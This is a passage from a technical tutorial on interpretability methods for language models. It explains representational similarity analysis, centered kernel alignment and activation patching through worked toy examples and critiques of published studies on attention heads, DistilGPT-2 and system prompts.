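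One way to remove the effect of place is to subtract the average activation for each place, which leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1) and raises the score for the name to 1. Partial correlation gives the same score without changing the activations. The place and name targets correlate at −0.5 because no two of the four prompts share both place and name, so the numerator is 0 + 0.87 × 0.5 = 0.43. The denominator is also 0.43, so the partial correlation is 1.

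That result doesn't mean the name has a large influence. A regression on squared distances is more informative about size:

D_ij² = 400 × (place differs) + 4 × (name differs)

This holds exactly for all six pairs, and the place has a hundred times the weight of the name.

A third approach uses only pairs that differ in place, to test whether the site encodes the name in the same way for both places. Pairs with the same name are 20 apart and pairs with different names are 20.1 apart, so the correlation is again 1. Suppose instead that a site used its second coordinate for the name in store prompts and a third coordinate in park prompts. Two store prompts with different names would still be 2 apart, as would two park prompts with different names, but every store prompt would be the same distance from every park prompt.

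The exact zero depends on having one prompt for each combination. With many identical copies of each prompt, the rank correlation for the name would approach 0.45, because copies lie at distance zero and always share a name. An ordinary correlation on raw distances would be only 0.05. Ranking discards the size of differences, so it can make a weak influence look moderate. In practice, prompts with the same place and name also differ in other ways, which would lower the rank correlation.

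### Choosing a distance

Euclidean distance gives the most weight to whatever varies most. If the researcher first rescales each coordinate to have the same variance, the scores for name and place both become 0.5. Cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two activations, leaves the score for the name at 0. However, a large component that all prompts share pushes every cosine towards 1 and can change the order of the cosine distances, while Euclidean distance is unaffected. A researcher who tries several distances and reports the best has therefore tested several hypotheses. Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, argues that the variety of similarity measures is one reason RSA can't establish that a network works in the same way as the brain.

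In brain data, noise makes distances too large, since random errors push two responses apart more often than together. A language model normally gives the same activation each time it processes the same prompt, so it has no such noise. But distances are also too large when each condition is an average over a group of prompts, such as all the prompts that repeat "John". If activations vary within a group with variance σ² in each of p dimensions, two averages of n independent prompts have an expected squared distance of 2pσ²/n even when the groups have the same true mean. With 768 dimensions and a variance of 1, that is about 31 for groups of 50 prompts and about 154 for groups of 10, so small groups look more distinct than large ones.

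Cross-validated distances correct this. The researcher divides the prompts into M independent subsets and multiplies differences from separate subsets. Schütt and colleagues use the estimator

d_ij = 1/(M(M − 1)) × Σ_m Σ_k≠m (x_mi − x_mj)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x_ki − x_kj)

where x_mi is the average activation for condition i in subset m, and C is the covariance of the variation within conditions. Chance differences in one subset have no consistent relation to those in another, so the estimate averages zero when the conditions don't differ. Individual estimates can be negative, and replacing those with zero would bring the bias back.

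### How high a score could be

A score of 0.4 might be close to the best possible or far below it. Neuroscientists estimate the best possible score with a noise ceiling. The upper bound is the score of the single RDM that best fits the data from everyone in the study. For the lower bound, they fit an RDM to everyone except one person, test it on the person left out, and repeat this for each person. The true model's expected score should lie between these bounds.

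Because a single language model has no group of subjects, a researcher can write several sets of prompts that cover the same conditions in different wording, and treat each set's RDM as if it came from a different subject. If the RDMs agree closely with each other but poorly with the target RDM, the site has a stable arrangement that the hypothesis doesn't explain.

Binary targets also limit how high the score can be. For a large set of prompts, if a fraction q of the pairs share the task variable and no activation distances are tied, the highest possible Spearman correlation is √(3q(1 − q)). This maximum is 0.87 when half the pairs match and lower when matches are rare, so scores from tasks with different numbers of categories are not directly comparable.

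### When different systems have the same geometry

A high score supports the claim that the task variable shapes the overall arrangement of activations on the prompts tested, although another variable with a similar pattern of distances could be responsible for the score. It doesn't show that later components read the variable, or that the circuit made it accessible. It also doesn't identify a direction to change in an experiment, because rotating all the activations together leaves every distance the same.

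Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, show how severe this last problem can be. They trained one image-recognition network on ordinary pictures in ten categories. They trained a second on the same pictures with one added pixel, whose position revealed the category. The second network relied on the pixel so completely that its accuracy was near chance without it. The researchers chose the positions so that categories far apart in the first network's RDM also had pixels far apart in the image. When the test pictures included the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained ones. When the pixel positions were unrelated to the distances in the first network's RDM, the score was much lower, although the pixel still predicted the category perfectly.

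Dujmović and colleagues repeated the experiment with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognising objects. A network that relied on a small patch matched the monkeys' RDM as well as a network trained on natural images did. To test whether such a match could arise without being designed, they placed the pixels in the last experiment using only the natural hierarchy of the categories, with animate things near each other and faces near other faces. This was enough for the network to match human brain data as well as a normally trained network did. Many features of real pictures, such as colour and texture, could follow the same hierarchy. They acknowledge that the experiments do not show that such confounds explain any published result.

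Their criticism is mainly of comparisons between two complex systems. They approve of comparing representations with target RDMs built from explicit hypotheses, which is how researchers usually apply RSA to circuits. But a target of zeros and ones is in one way easier to match, because it treats all pairs from different categories alike. Any feature that identifies the category can therefore produce a high score, whatever the distances between its values.

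The four IOI prompts contain a confound of this kind, because the repeated name also determines the position of its first mention. The target RDMs for name and position are therefore identical, and the partial correlation is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. Adding the four prompts that begin "When John and Mary" reduces the correlation between these targets from 1 to −0.17, so RSA can distinguish name from position.

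Better model comparison addresses part of the problem. Schütt and colleagues note that RDM correlations are usually positive even between very different systems, because physically similar stimuli tend to produce similar responses in all of them. They therefore give little weight to a score merely above zero, and compare each hypothesis with its rivals and with the noise ceiling. For a circuit, the rivals could include targets based on shared words, prompt length and token position. Schütt and colleagues also resample the stimuli with replacement to estimate how much the results would vary with a new set of stimuli. They exclude pairs of a stimulus and its own copy, since every hypothesis predicts a distance of zero for these.

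Resampling can't remove a confound present throughout the stimulus set, so researchers have to change the stimuli. Dujmovic (2024), in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, calls for images manipulated to break specific confounds. Prompts are easier to manipulate than photographs because a researcher can often change one word and leave the rest alone, but someone still has to think of the confound first.

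### Attention heads that organise concepts and heads that affect answers

Few studies have both applied RSA to individual components of a language model and intervened on those components. The most detailed, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), tested whether the heads that organise prompts by concept are also the heads that affect the answer. It used two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models. Each prompt gave several examples of a concept, meaning a relation such as that between a word and its antonym, and then a new word for the model to complete in the same way. The prompts covered seven concepts in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice in English. There were 50 prompts for each combination of concept and format, or 1,050 in total.

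For every attention head, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs on each pair of prompts and correlated the results with a target that marked pairs with the same concept. Only 14% of the pairs share a concept, so the highest possible score was about 0.60. They also measured each head's effect by activation patching. They scrambled the examples in the prompts so that the examples no longer illustrated the concept, replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. The table shows how many heads ranked in the top 100 on both measures. The last column gives the number that two random sets of 100 heads would share on average, given the total number of heads in each model.

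| Model | Shared in top 5 | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 100 | Expected by chance in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

A high RSA score was a poor guide to which heads mattered most under patching, because the top heads on the two measures were almost entirely different. However, the top 100 heads in each ranking shared roughly three to seven times as many heads as chance would predict.

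Opiełka and colleagues then summed the outputs of the top heads from each ranking. The sum from the patching heads is known as a function vector, and they named the sum from the RSA heads a concept vector. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors clustered by question format, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 within a format, while concept vectors clustered mainly by concept. Concept vectors clustered this way partly because the researchers had selected the RSA heads for this property.

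Function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. This doesn't establish Opiełka and colleagues' conclusion that these heads have no linearly accessible representation of the concept that works across formats, because a large format component could hide a shared concept direction. Something similar happens in the four-prompt example, where prompts 1 and 3 share a repeated name and have a cosine similarity of −0.98, yet one linear probe reads the name from both. Within multiple-choice prompts alone, three heads that ranked highly under patching in every format did cluster by concept. Training a probe on one format and testing it on another would test whether the formats share a concept direction.

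To test further whether the RSA heads had an effect, the researchers patched head outputs from one format into prompts in another, for all six combinations. In each combination, the five most influential heads included one to four of the original patching heads and none of the top five RSA heads. Two of the six results are weak evidence, because no head raised the probability by more than 0.02 when the researchers patched from open-ended into multiple-choice prompts.

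The RSA heads can still influence the output. In one test, a prompt mixed English antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". Llama 3.1 70B gave the antonym "sweet" a probability of 2%. Adding the antonym concept vector to the residual stream raised this by 49 percentage points when the vector came from English prompts, 54 when it came from French prompts and 35 when it came from multiple-choice prompts. The function vector from English prompts raised it by 56 points, but the one from multiple-choice prompts mostly increased the probability of an opening bracket. The researchers had multiplied the vectors by 10, so these directions may have different effects in normal operation. Concept vectors had little effect on prompts without examples.

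In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) worked in the opposite order, first using patching to choose heads and then RSA to describe them. They gave Llama3-70B sequences of arbitrary words that followed one of two rules. In "sun pen sun", the last word repeats the first, and in "pen sun sun" it repeats the second, so the same word can play two different roles. The model had to infer the rule from two examples and complete a third, which it did correctly 95% of the time.

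Yang and colleagues built one target matrix for a site that groups prompts by role and another for a site that groups them by word, and tested both on 40 sets of words with four prompts each. Two types of head, in the early and middle layers, mostly matched the role target. A third type, in later layers, matched the word target. The first two types also showed traces of the word pattern, so their representation of the role was not fully abstract. Yang and colleagues judged these matches from images of the matrices and gave no correlation coefficients, so it is hard to say how strong the traces were.

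Some separation by role was inevitable in this result because patching had picked out early and middle heads whose outputs changed when the same word changed roles. RSA added evidence that different words in the same role produce similar outputs. Ablation supported the heads' importance. Removing the highest-scoring heads of any type quickly drove the probability of the correct answer to zero, whereas removing low-scoring heads from the same layers did so only when almost all the heads were gone.

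The two studies seem to disagree about function vectors. Yang and colleagues found that, in the middle layers, a head's patching score correlated at 0.82 with its contribution to function vectors, so the heads they describe as organised by abstract role are largely function-vector heads. Opiełka and colleagues found that function-vector heads in a later version of the same model were organised mainly by format. All of Yang and colleagues' prompts had the same format, so format could not contribute to the distances they measured. Adding prompts with the same rules in a second format would test whether the heads are still organised by role.

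## Centered kernel alignment: comparing layers and ablated models

While RSA usually tests a site against a hypothesis about the task, centered kernel alignment (CKA) usually compares a site with another site, or with itself after an ablation. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed CKA for comparing neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. CKA needs no task labels, so two representations can match closely without the task variable contributing to the match.

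### From activations to a score

Let X hold one set of activations, with one row per prompt, and let Y hold the other, with the same prompts in the same order. The two can have different numbers of columns. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator is large when the columns of X and Y vary together across prompts, and the denominator removes the effect of overall size.

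CKA can also be computed from pairs of prompts. The Gram matrix XXᵀ contains the inner product of the activations for each pair of prompts, and CKA is the cosine similarity between the Gram matrices of X and Y. CKA is therefore closely related to RSA between two sites, because subtracting the row and column means from a matrix of squared Euclidean distances gives −2 times the Gram matrix.

The table shows this for the four prompts from the earlier example. Their activations are (±10, ±1), with the place in the first coordinate and the repeated name in the second. One ablation sets the name coordinate to zero, and the other sets the place coordinate to zero.

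| Version | Activations | Inner products of prompt 1 with prompts 1, 2, 3 and 4 | CKA with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (±10, ±1) | 101, 99, −99, −101 | 1 |
| Name erased | (±10, 0) | 100, 100, −100, −100 | 0.99995 |
| Place erased | (0, ±1) | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.01 |

In the original, XᵀX is diagonal with entries 400 and 4, and its norm is 400.02. Erasing the name gives a CKA of 400²/(400.02 × 400) = 0.99995, and erasing the place gives 4²/(400.02 × 4) = 0.01. So CKA hardly changes when the ablation destroys the name, which determines the answer, but falls almost to zero when it destroys only the place, which is a nuisance variable.

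Kornblith and colleagues rewrite the formula in a way that explains this:

CKA = Σ_i Σ_j λ_i μ_j (u_i·v_j)² / (√(Σ_i λ_i²) √(Σ_j μ_j²))

Here u_i is a principal component of X (a pattern of variation across the prompts) and λ_i is the variance it explains, while v_j and μ_j are the equivalents for Y. CKA multiplies the variances, so a variable with a hundredth of the variance in both X and Y gets a ten-thousandth of the weight. *AttnDiff* (2026), which uses CKA to recognise modified copies of language models, gives a general bound. If an ablation changes the Gram matrix by a fraction ε of its norm, 1 − CKA is at most 2ε². Erasing the name gives ε = 0.01, so CKA can't fall by more than 0.0002.

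The same problem occurs in real networks. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier experiments in which Ding and colleagues removed the lowest-variance principal components from a network's activations. Probe accuracy fell significantly, but CKA barely changed.

### Rotation, scaling and other linear maps

CKA stays the same if we rotate either set of activations or multiply all of its values by the same nonzero number, but other invertible linear maps can change it. Multiplying only the name coordinate by 10 turns the activations into (±10, ±10), and their CKA with the original is 0.71, although a later component could undo the change by dividing one weight by 10. Mechanistic Validity's *E04 — Centered Kernel Alignment* is therefore wrong to describe a score of 1 as identical structure "up to linear transformation".

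Kornblith and colleagues chose this limited invariance deliberately. They proved that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear map gives the same score to any two representations with at least as many dimensions as examples, provided the examples are linearly independent. They also tested whether CKA could match layers between ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, the layer of another with the highest CKA score was the corresponding one 99.3% of the time. For canonical correlation analysis, an older method that is unaffected by every invertible linear map, the figure was at most 15.1% across the variants they tried.

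Because CKA is invariant to rotation, a score of 1 also doesn't show that later components can use the activations as they did before. If an ablation rotated the four activations by 90 degrees, CKA would remain 1, but a later component that reads the second coordinate would now receive the place instead of the name.

### Too few prompts

With few prompts, ordinary CKA gives high scores to unrelated activations. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for matrices of independent random numbers. If both have n rows and p columns, it simplifies to

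CKA ≈ p / (p + n + 1)

Activations in GPT-2 small have 768 dimensions, so the expected score is 0.07 for 10,000 prompts, 0.43 for 1,000 and 0.88 for 100. Real activations vary mainly along a few directions, which reduces the bias.

The bias comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrix. Each prompt's inner product with itself is positive, and in high dimensions these entries can be much larger than the rest, which makes any two Gram matrices look alike. The debiased estimator sets the diagonals to zero and calculates

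H(K, L) = [tr(KL) + (1ᵀK1)(1ᵀL1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀKL1)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

where K and L are the resulting matrices and 1 is a column of ones. The score is H(K, L)/√(H(K, K) H(L, L)), which can be negative.

Murphy and colleagues compared image classifiers with recordings of brain activity from people viewing the same images. When they shuffled the recordings so they no longer matched the images, ordinary CKA stayed about the same or fell only slightly, while debiased CKA was zero. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding random noise to language model activations raised ordinary CKA.

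Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists, so debiasing can reduce the bias but not eliminate it. They analyse a related measure, based on the squared difference between the two Gram matrices, that has an unbiased estimator. Researchers can also shuffle the prompts in one matrix many times to see which scores arise by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that CKA corrected using these shuffled scores closely matches debiased CKA.

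None of these corrections helps with the four prompts. The score of 0.99995 is exact for any population in which the four activations are equally common. Erasing the place changes Xiong and colleagues' squared distance 10,000 times as much as erasing the name does.

### Heatmaps of layers

Researchers often calculate CKA for every pair of layers in a model and plot the results as a heatmap. A block of high scores means a run of consecutive layers arranges the prompts similarly, and a sharp edge means the arrangement changes from one layer to the next. Mechanistic Validity's guide interprets blocks as "distinct computational phases", but notes that the heatmap doesn't show what information changes between blocks.

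Sometimes a block does reflect the model's computation. Kornblith and colleagues built an image classifier with eight times the usual number of layers, and CKA showed that more than half of them closely resembled the last one. The accuracy of linear probes stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which confirmed that these layers contributed little.

But a block can also come from a small group of inputs. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) found that the layers in a block shared one dominant principal component, and that removing it nearly erased the block. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced this component to a small group of images with very large activations. These images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another that differed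 only in its random starting weights. Removing the 10% of images with the strongest effect eliminated the block in all three networks they examined, and in one of them removing 1% was enough. These were image models, but a few prompts or token positions with unusually large activations could produce a block in a language model too.

The residual stream is a running sum, so neighbouring layers share most of their contents and usually have a CKA close to 1. Suppose the stream holds only the place, as (±10, 0), and the next layer adds the repeated name, giving (±10, ±1). The CKA between the two layers is 0.99995, so the heatmap would show no boundary between them, even though the second layer is the first from which the task variable can be decoded.

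Comparing component outputs avoids this. The new layer wrote (0, ±1), and the CKA between that output and the earlier stream is exactly 0. Kornblith and colleagues saw a similar difference in image classifiers with residual connections, where activations resembled each other after each addition to the stream but not inside the blocks that computed the additions. The drawback of comparing component outputs is that CKA ignores overall size, so an output too small to affect the stream counts as much as a large one.

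In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) calculated CKA between 11 sites inside the attention and MLP computations of every layer, for six base models and for versions of them further trained in reasoning. From each table of scores they derived a coordinate for each site, then looked for neighbouring layers whose coordinates differed most between the two versions. Copying those layers from the reasoning model into a third, instruction-tuned version raised its average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks by 3.2 to 5.1 percentage points. Choosing layers by how much their CKA scores had changed gave lower accuracy in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, so the size of the change was a worse guide to which layers mattered than the coordinate derived from the same scores.

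### Testing the 0.9 rule for ablated models

To compare a full model with an ablated one, a researcher runs both on the same prompts, records activations at the same site and calculates CKA between them. According to Mechanistic Validity's guide, a score above 0.9 means the circuit "preserves nearly all representational structure", and a score below 0.5 means the ablation has destroyed a significant part of it.

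Suppose one circuit in the four-prompt example writes the place coordinate and another writes the name coordinate. If we keep only the place circuit, CKA is 0.99995, so the circuit passes even though it carries no information about the answer. If we keep only the name circuit, CKA is 0.01, so the circuit fails even though a later component that reads the name coordinate would behave exactly as before. In a site with two uncorrelated directions, erasing the weaker one lowers CKA below 0.9 only if that direction accounts for more than about a third of the variance. Few task variables are likely to account for that much of the variance in a residual stream.

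The guide acknowledges that the score doesn't show whether the preserved structure is relevant to the task, and recommends adding RSA. Ordinary RSA would also miss the name here, but subtracting the average activation for each place helps CKA as it helped RSA. After this subtraction, the name circuit alone scores 1, and the place circuit alone has no variation left to compare. Many small ablations leave most of the residual stream intact, so a score of 0.9 may not be unusual. Ablating random sets of components of the same size would test this.

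CKA similarity and task performance can fall together in ablated models. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) removed up to 40% of the connections in one layer of a transformer, and both measures stayed high. We would expect this agreement if most of the variation in the activations is relevant to the task, so it doesn't show that the two measures would also agree for a circuit that carries one small variable.

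High CKA doesn't mean that two parts of a model are interchangeable, either. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with four parallel residual streams. They set two streams to zero, restored one of them, and measured how much of the change in the model's predictions this reversed. Streams 1 and 3 had fairly similar activations according to CKA. When both were set to zero, restoring stream 3 reversed 82.4% of the change on average, while restoring stream 1 reversed 66.6%.

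### Outliers and deliberate manipulation

CKA can also be low when two sets of activations are alike in every way relevant to the task. Davari and colleagues generated two clusters of 10,000 points each in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cluster away from the other. Each cluster kept its internal arrangement and the two stayed separate, but CKA with the original points soon dropped below 0.2. They also proved that moving a single point far enough brings CKA down to a limit roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of points. An ablation can therefore look destructive because of its effect on a single prompt.

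Davari and colleagues then showed that networks with very different heatmaps can behave almost the same. They retrained an image classifier to produce heatmaps of their choice while keeping its outputs close to the original. Maximising the similarity between the first and last layers reduced accuracy only from 85.9% to 85.4%, and so did minimising the similarity between all layers. A network trained to produce a heatmap resembling a Christmas tree reached 85.5%. Ordinary training doesn't aim for a particular heatmap, and they note that some of the changes they studied may not arise in many applications.

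Some researchers recommend using several similarity measures together. A 2023 survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, found that no single measure tracked changes in behaviour best across all the tests it reviewed.

### System prompts that barely change CKA

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) used CKA within individual language models to study system prompts, the instructions that developers place before a user's message. For 17 models, they compared each layer's activations on the same 100 queries with and without each of 20 system prompts, and counted a layer as changed if the average CKA was below 0.95. In the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a persona changed 50.3% of layers on average, while safety instructions changed 7.3%, close to the 4.9% for near-neutral instructions. But a linear probe could identify the type of system prompt at every layer with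 at least 85% accuracy. Usama and Chang concluded that the models encode safety instructions without deeply acting on them.

The four-prompt example shows why this conclusion doesn't follow. A change along one low-variance direction can determine the answer while leaving CKA near 1, and Usama and Chang themselves cite evidence that a single direction controls whether a model refuses a request. They also used the ordinary estimator on the tokens of one query at a time, which biases the scores towards 1 because a query has far fewer tokens than an activation has dimensions. The probe's cross-validation apparently let the same system prompts appear in both the training and test data, so the probe could have learned to recognise individual prompts instead of their type.

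For a causal test, the researchers ran the models with system prompts on ten coding queries and replaced the activations of five layers with those from a run without the system prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, replacing the five layers with the lowest CKA changed the amount of code in the output more than replacing the five with the highest. This supports CKA as a rough guide to where system prompts have large effects. The result doesn't show that safety instructions have little effect, because they measured the amount of code, not refusals.

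### GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2

In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) used CKA to compare GPT-2 small with DistilGPT-2, which has six layers instead of twelve. DistilGPT-2's developers initialised it with every other layer of GPT-2 and trained it to imitate GPT-2's predictions. Faumi and Sumanathilaka calculated debiased CKA on 1,000 short children's stories, averaging the activations over the tokens in each story.

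Faumi and Sumanathilaka matched the layers of DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2 in two ways. Same-index matching pairs layers with the same number, so DistilGPT-2's last layer, layer 5, is paired with GPT-2's layer 5. Proportional matching pairs layers at the same relative depth, so DistilGPT-2's last layer is paired with GPT-2's layer 11. Early layers had a CKA of 0.9998 under both methods. Late layers had a CKA of 0.790 under proportional matching and 0.314 under same-index matching. These appear to be averages, since the lowest scores were 0.662 and 0.165, respectively. Faumi and Sumanathilaka infer that DistilGPT-2 compresses GPT-2's sequence of representations into fewer steps instead of stopping partway through it. This was likely even before the comparison, because DistilGPT-2's layers began as copies of layers from throughout GPT-2 and its last layer has to support similar predictions.

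They then tested IOI and the greater-than task, for which earlier researchers had found circuits in GPT-2. In the greater-than task, a prompt says that an event lasted from, say, "the year 1732 to the year 17", and the model should complete the second year with a number above 32.

| Measure | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| IOI accuracy | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| IOI logit difference | 2.94 | −0.47 |
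| Greater-than accuracy | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Total probability of correct years | 0.855 | 0.750 |

DistilGPT-2 kept 87.7% of GPT-2's performance on the greater-than task, measured as the ratio of the two probabilities. On IOI it did worse than guessing between the two names, because it tended to choose the repeated one. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that it may favour names that occur more often, but they didn't test this.

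CKA could not have predicted that the two tasks would turn out so differently, because each pair of layers had a single score, calculated on stories unrelated to either task. Averaging over tokens also obscures information that a circuit holds at one position, such as the final "to" in an IOI prompt. Calculating scores separately on each task's prompts, at the positions where the circuits act, would have been a fairer test. Even then, a moderate score would be weak evidence of shared ability. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* reports moderate CKA between different kinds of small networks even when all of them performed near chance.

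Faumi and Sumanathilaka also used activation patching, replacing a head's output on an altered prompt with its output on the original. Nineteen of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit are in layers 6 to 11, which DistilGPT-2 lacks. They patched the DistilGPT-2 heads with the same layer and head numbers as the other seven, and this restored almost nothing, apart from a small effect of the induction heads. This is weak evidence that the early part of the circuit is missing, because the CKA results suggest that layers with the same number often don't correspond, so some of these may have been the wrong heads. DistilGPT-2 also usually gets the original prompts wrong, so there was little correct behaviour to restore.

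They also searched DistilGPT-2 for replacements for the Name Mover Heads. Some candidates' attention patterns correlated with those of the original heads at up to 0.78, but none attended more to the correct name than to the repeated one.

For the greater-than task, the researchers patched two early heads that process the starting year. In DistilGPT-2, these heads restored 52% and 47% of the difference between the altered and original prompts, compared with 61% and 56% in GPT-2. They also found that head 1 in layer 4 of DistilGPT-2 has nearly the same attention pattern as head 1 in layer 9 of GPT-2, which compares the years, with an average correlation of 0.945. They conclude that DistilGPT-2 actively moved this mechanism to an earlier layer. But proportional matching pairs these two layers, and the heads have the same number, so the DistilGPT-2 head may have begun as a copy of the GPT-2 head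 and kept its function. The researchers didn't patch this head, so they didn't test whether DistilGPT-2 relies on it.

They explain the contrast by proposing that a circuit survives if its essential steps fit into the smaller model's depth. Missing layers alone can't explain the contrast, because four of the six heads in the greater-than circuit are also in layers that DistilGPT-2 lacks. The IOI circuit needs a longer chain of heads, each relying on the one before, which fits their account. But with one pair of models and two tasks, other differences between the circuits could explain the result equally well.

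## Activation patching: testing whether a component matters

Probes, RSA and CKA describe activations that the model has already computed, so they can't show how the model would answer if the activation at a site were different. Activation patching tests this by replacing that activation with one from another run. The result depends on the prompts, the direction of the replacement and how the rest of the model responds.

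### Running the experiment

The researcher pairs a clean prompt, on which the model gives the right answer, with a corrupted prompt that differs in the task variable and in as little else as possible. For IOI, both prompts can begin "When Mary and John went to the store", with the clean one ending "John gave a drink to" and the corrupted one "Mary gave a drink to". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs of the model:

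1. Run the clean prompt and store ("cache") its activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, replacing the activation at one site with the stored clean activation.

The researcher repeats the third run for every site of interest and scores each by its normalised recovery:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". If the clean run scores 3.0, the corrupted run −1.0 and the patched run 2.0, recovery is (2.0 + 1.0)/(3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75. A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference from the corrupted run, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value.

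Scores can fall outside this range. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) proves that recovery is exactly 1 at a complete cut, a set of sites through which every difference between the two runs must pass. The residual stream at all positions after one layer is a complete cut, so researchers can check their code by confirming that patching it gives a recovery of 1. This guarantee doesn't hold for a partial set of sites. In one of seven models the paper tested on sentiment, patching only the adjective and verb positions gave a recovery of about 1.2 at two of the layers. Patching the remaining positions as well would have brought it down to 1.

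### Sufficiency and necessity

Putting clean activations into a corrupted run, as above, is called denoising. It tests whether the clean activation at a site is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising is the reverse: the researcher puts a corrupted activation into a clean run, to test whether the clean activation is necessary for keeping the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show why the two can disagree. Suppose the model gets the right answer, scored as 1, only when a later component receives the right signal from A and B, or from at least one of them:

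| How the later component combines A and B | Gain from restoring A in a corrupted run | Loss from corrupting A in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both (A AND B) | 0 | 1 |
| Needs either (A OR B) | 1 | 0 |

Denoising misses A when the model needs both signals, because B is still corrupted. If either signal is enough, noising misses A because the model can still use the intact B. Whether a site is "sufficient" or "necessary" therefore depends on the state of the rest of the model.

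A successful denoising patch also doesn't show that the site computed the information. The clean activation already reflects the earlier layers' processing of the clean prompt, so patching the last layer's residual stream at the final position always restores the answer.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how often the two directions disagree in practice. They write the noising effect as

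noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

where the interaction measures how far a component's effect depends on the rest of the model. In the table, it is +1 for AND and −1 for OR. For IOI in GPT-2 small, with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompts, restoring one of the Name Mover Heads raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head did. Corrupting the same head lowered it by only 0.294. The Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads showed the opposite pattern. All nine ranked in the top 26 under noising, but only one did under denoising, because their signal has little effect unless other heads are also processing the clean prompt.

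The two rankings of heads disagree more when the prompts differ more. In GPT-2 small, they correlated at 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differed in one word, and at 0.919 for IOI when the corrupted prompt only swapped names. With three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.509, and to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. A study that reports only one direction may therefore miss a class of heads.

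Single-site scores also don't add up to the effect of patching several sites together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that corrupting all 26 heads in the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact but lower it when the circuit is corrupted.

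### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation is noising with a different replacement activation. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation takes it from another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for most activations, so setting a component to zero isn't the same as removing its information.

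Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. Let a be a component's activation on a prompt, a′ its activation on a matched prompt with the opposite answer, and m the midpoint between them. A replacement value v then has the dose

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

The dose is 1 for the original activation, −1 for the activation from the matched prompt, and 0 for their midpoint, which favours neither answer.

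Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones, with equal numbers of each. Mean ablation sets it to 4, a dose of 0. Zero ablation gives true statements a dose of −4, which pushes the activation far past its value for false statements. For false statements the dose is +4, so zero ablation exaggerates the signal it was supposed to remove. Averaging the results over true and false statements could completely hide these opposite effects.

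Zhang and Nanda found related problems with adding random noise to the embeddings of key words, an older way to corrupt a prompt. In clean IOI prompts, the Name Mover Heads gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average. After the researchers added noise to the second mention of the subject, the heads gave the two names similar shares, 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads recovered only 0.49 of the logit difference, compared with 1.04 when the researchers replaced that mention with the other name instead of adding noise. The noise had evidently disrupted more than the information about which name was repeated.

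### Choosing the corruption and the metric

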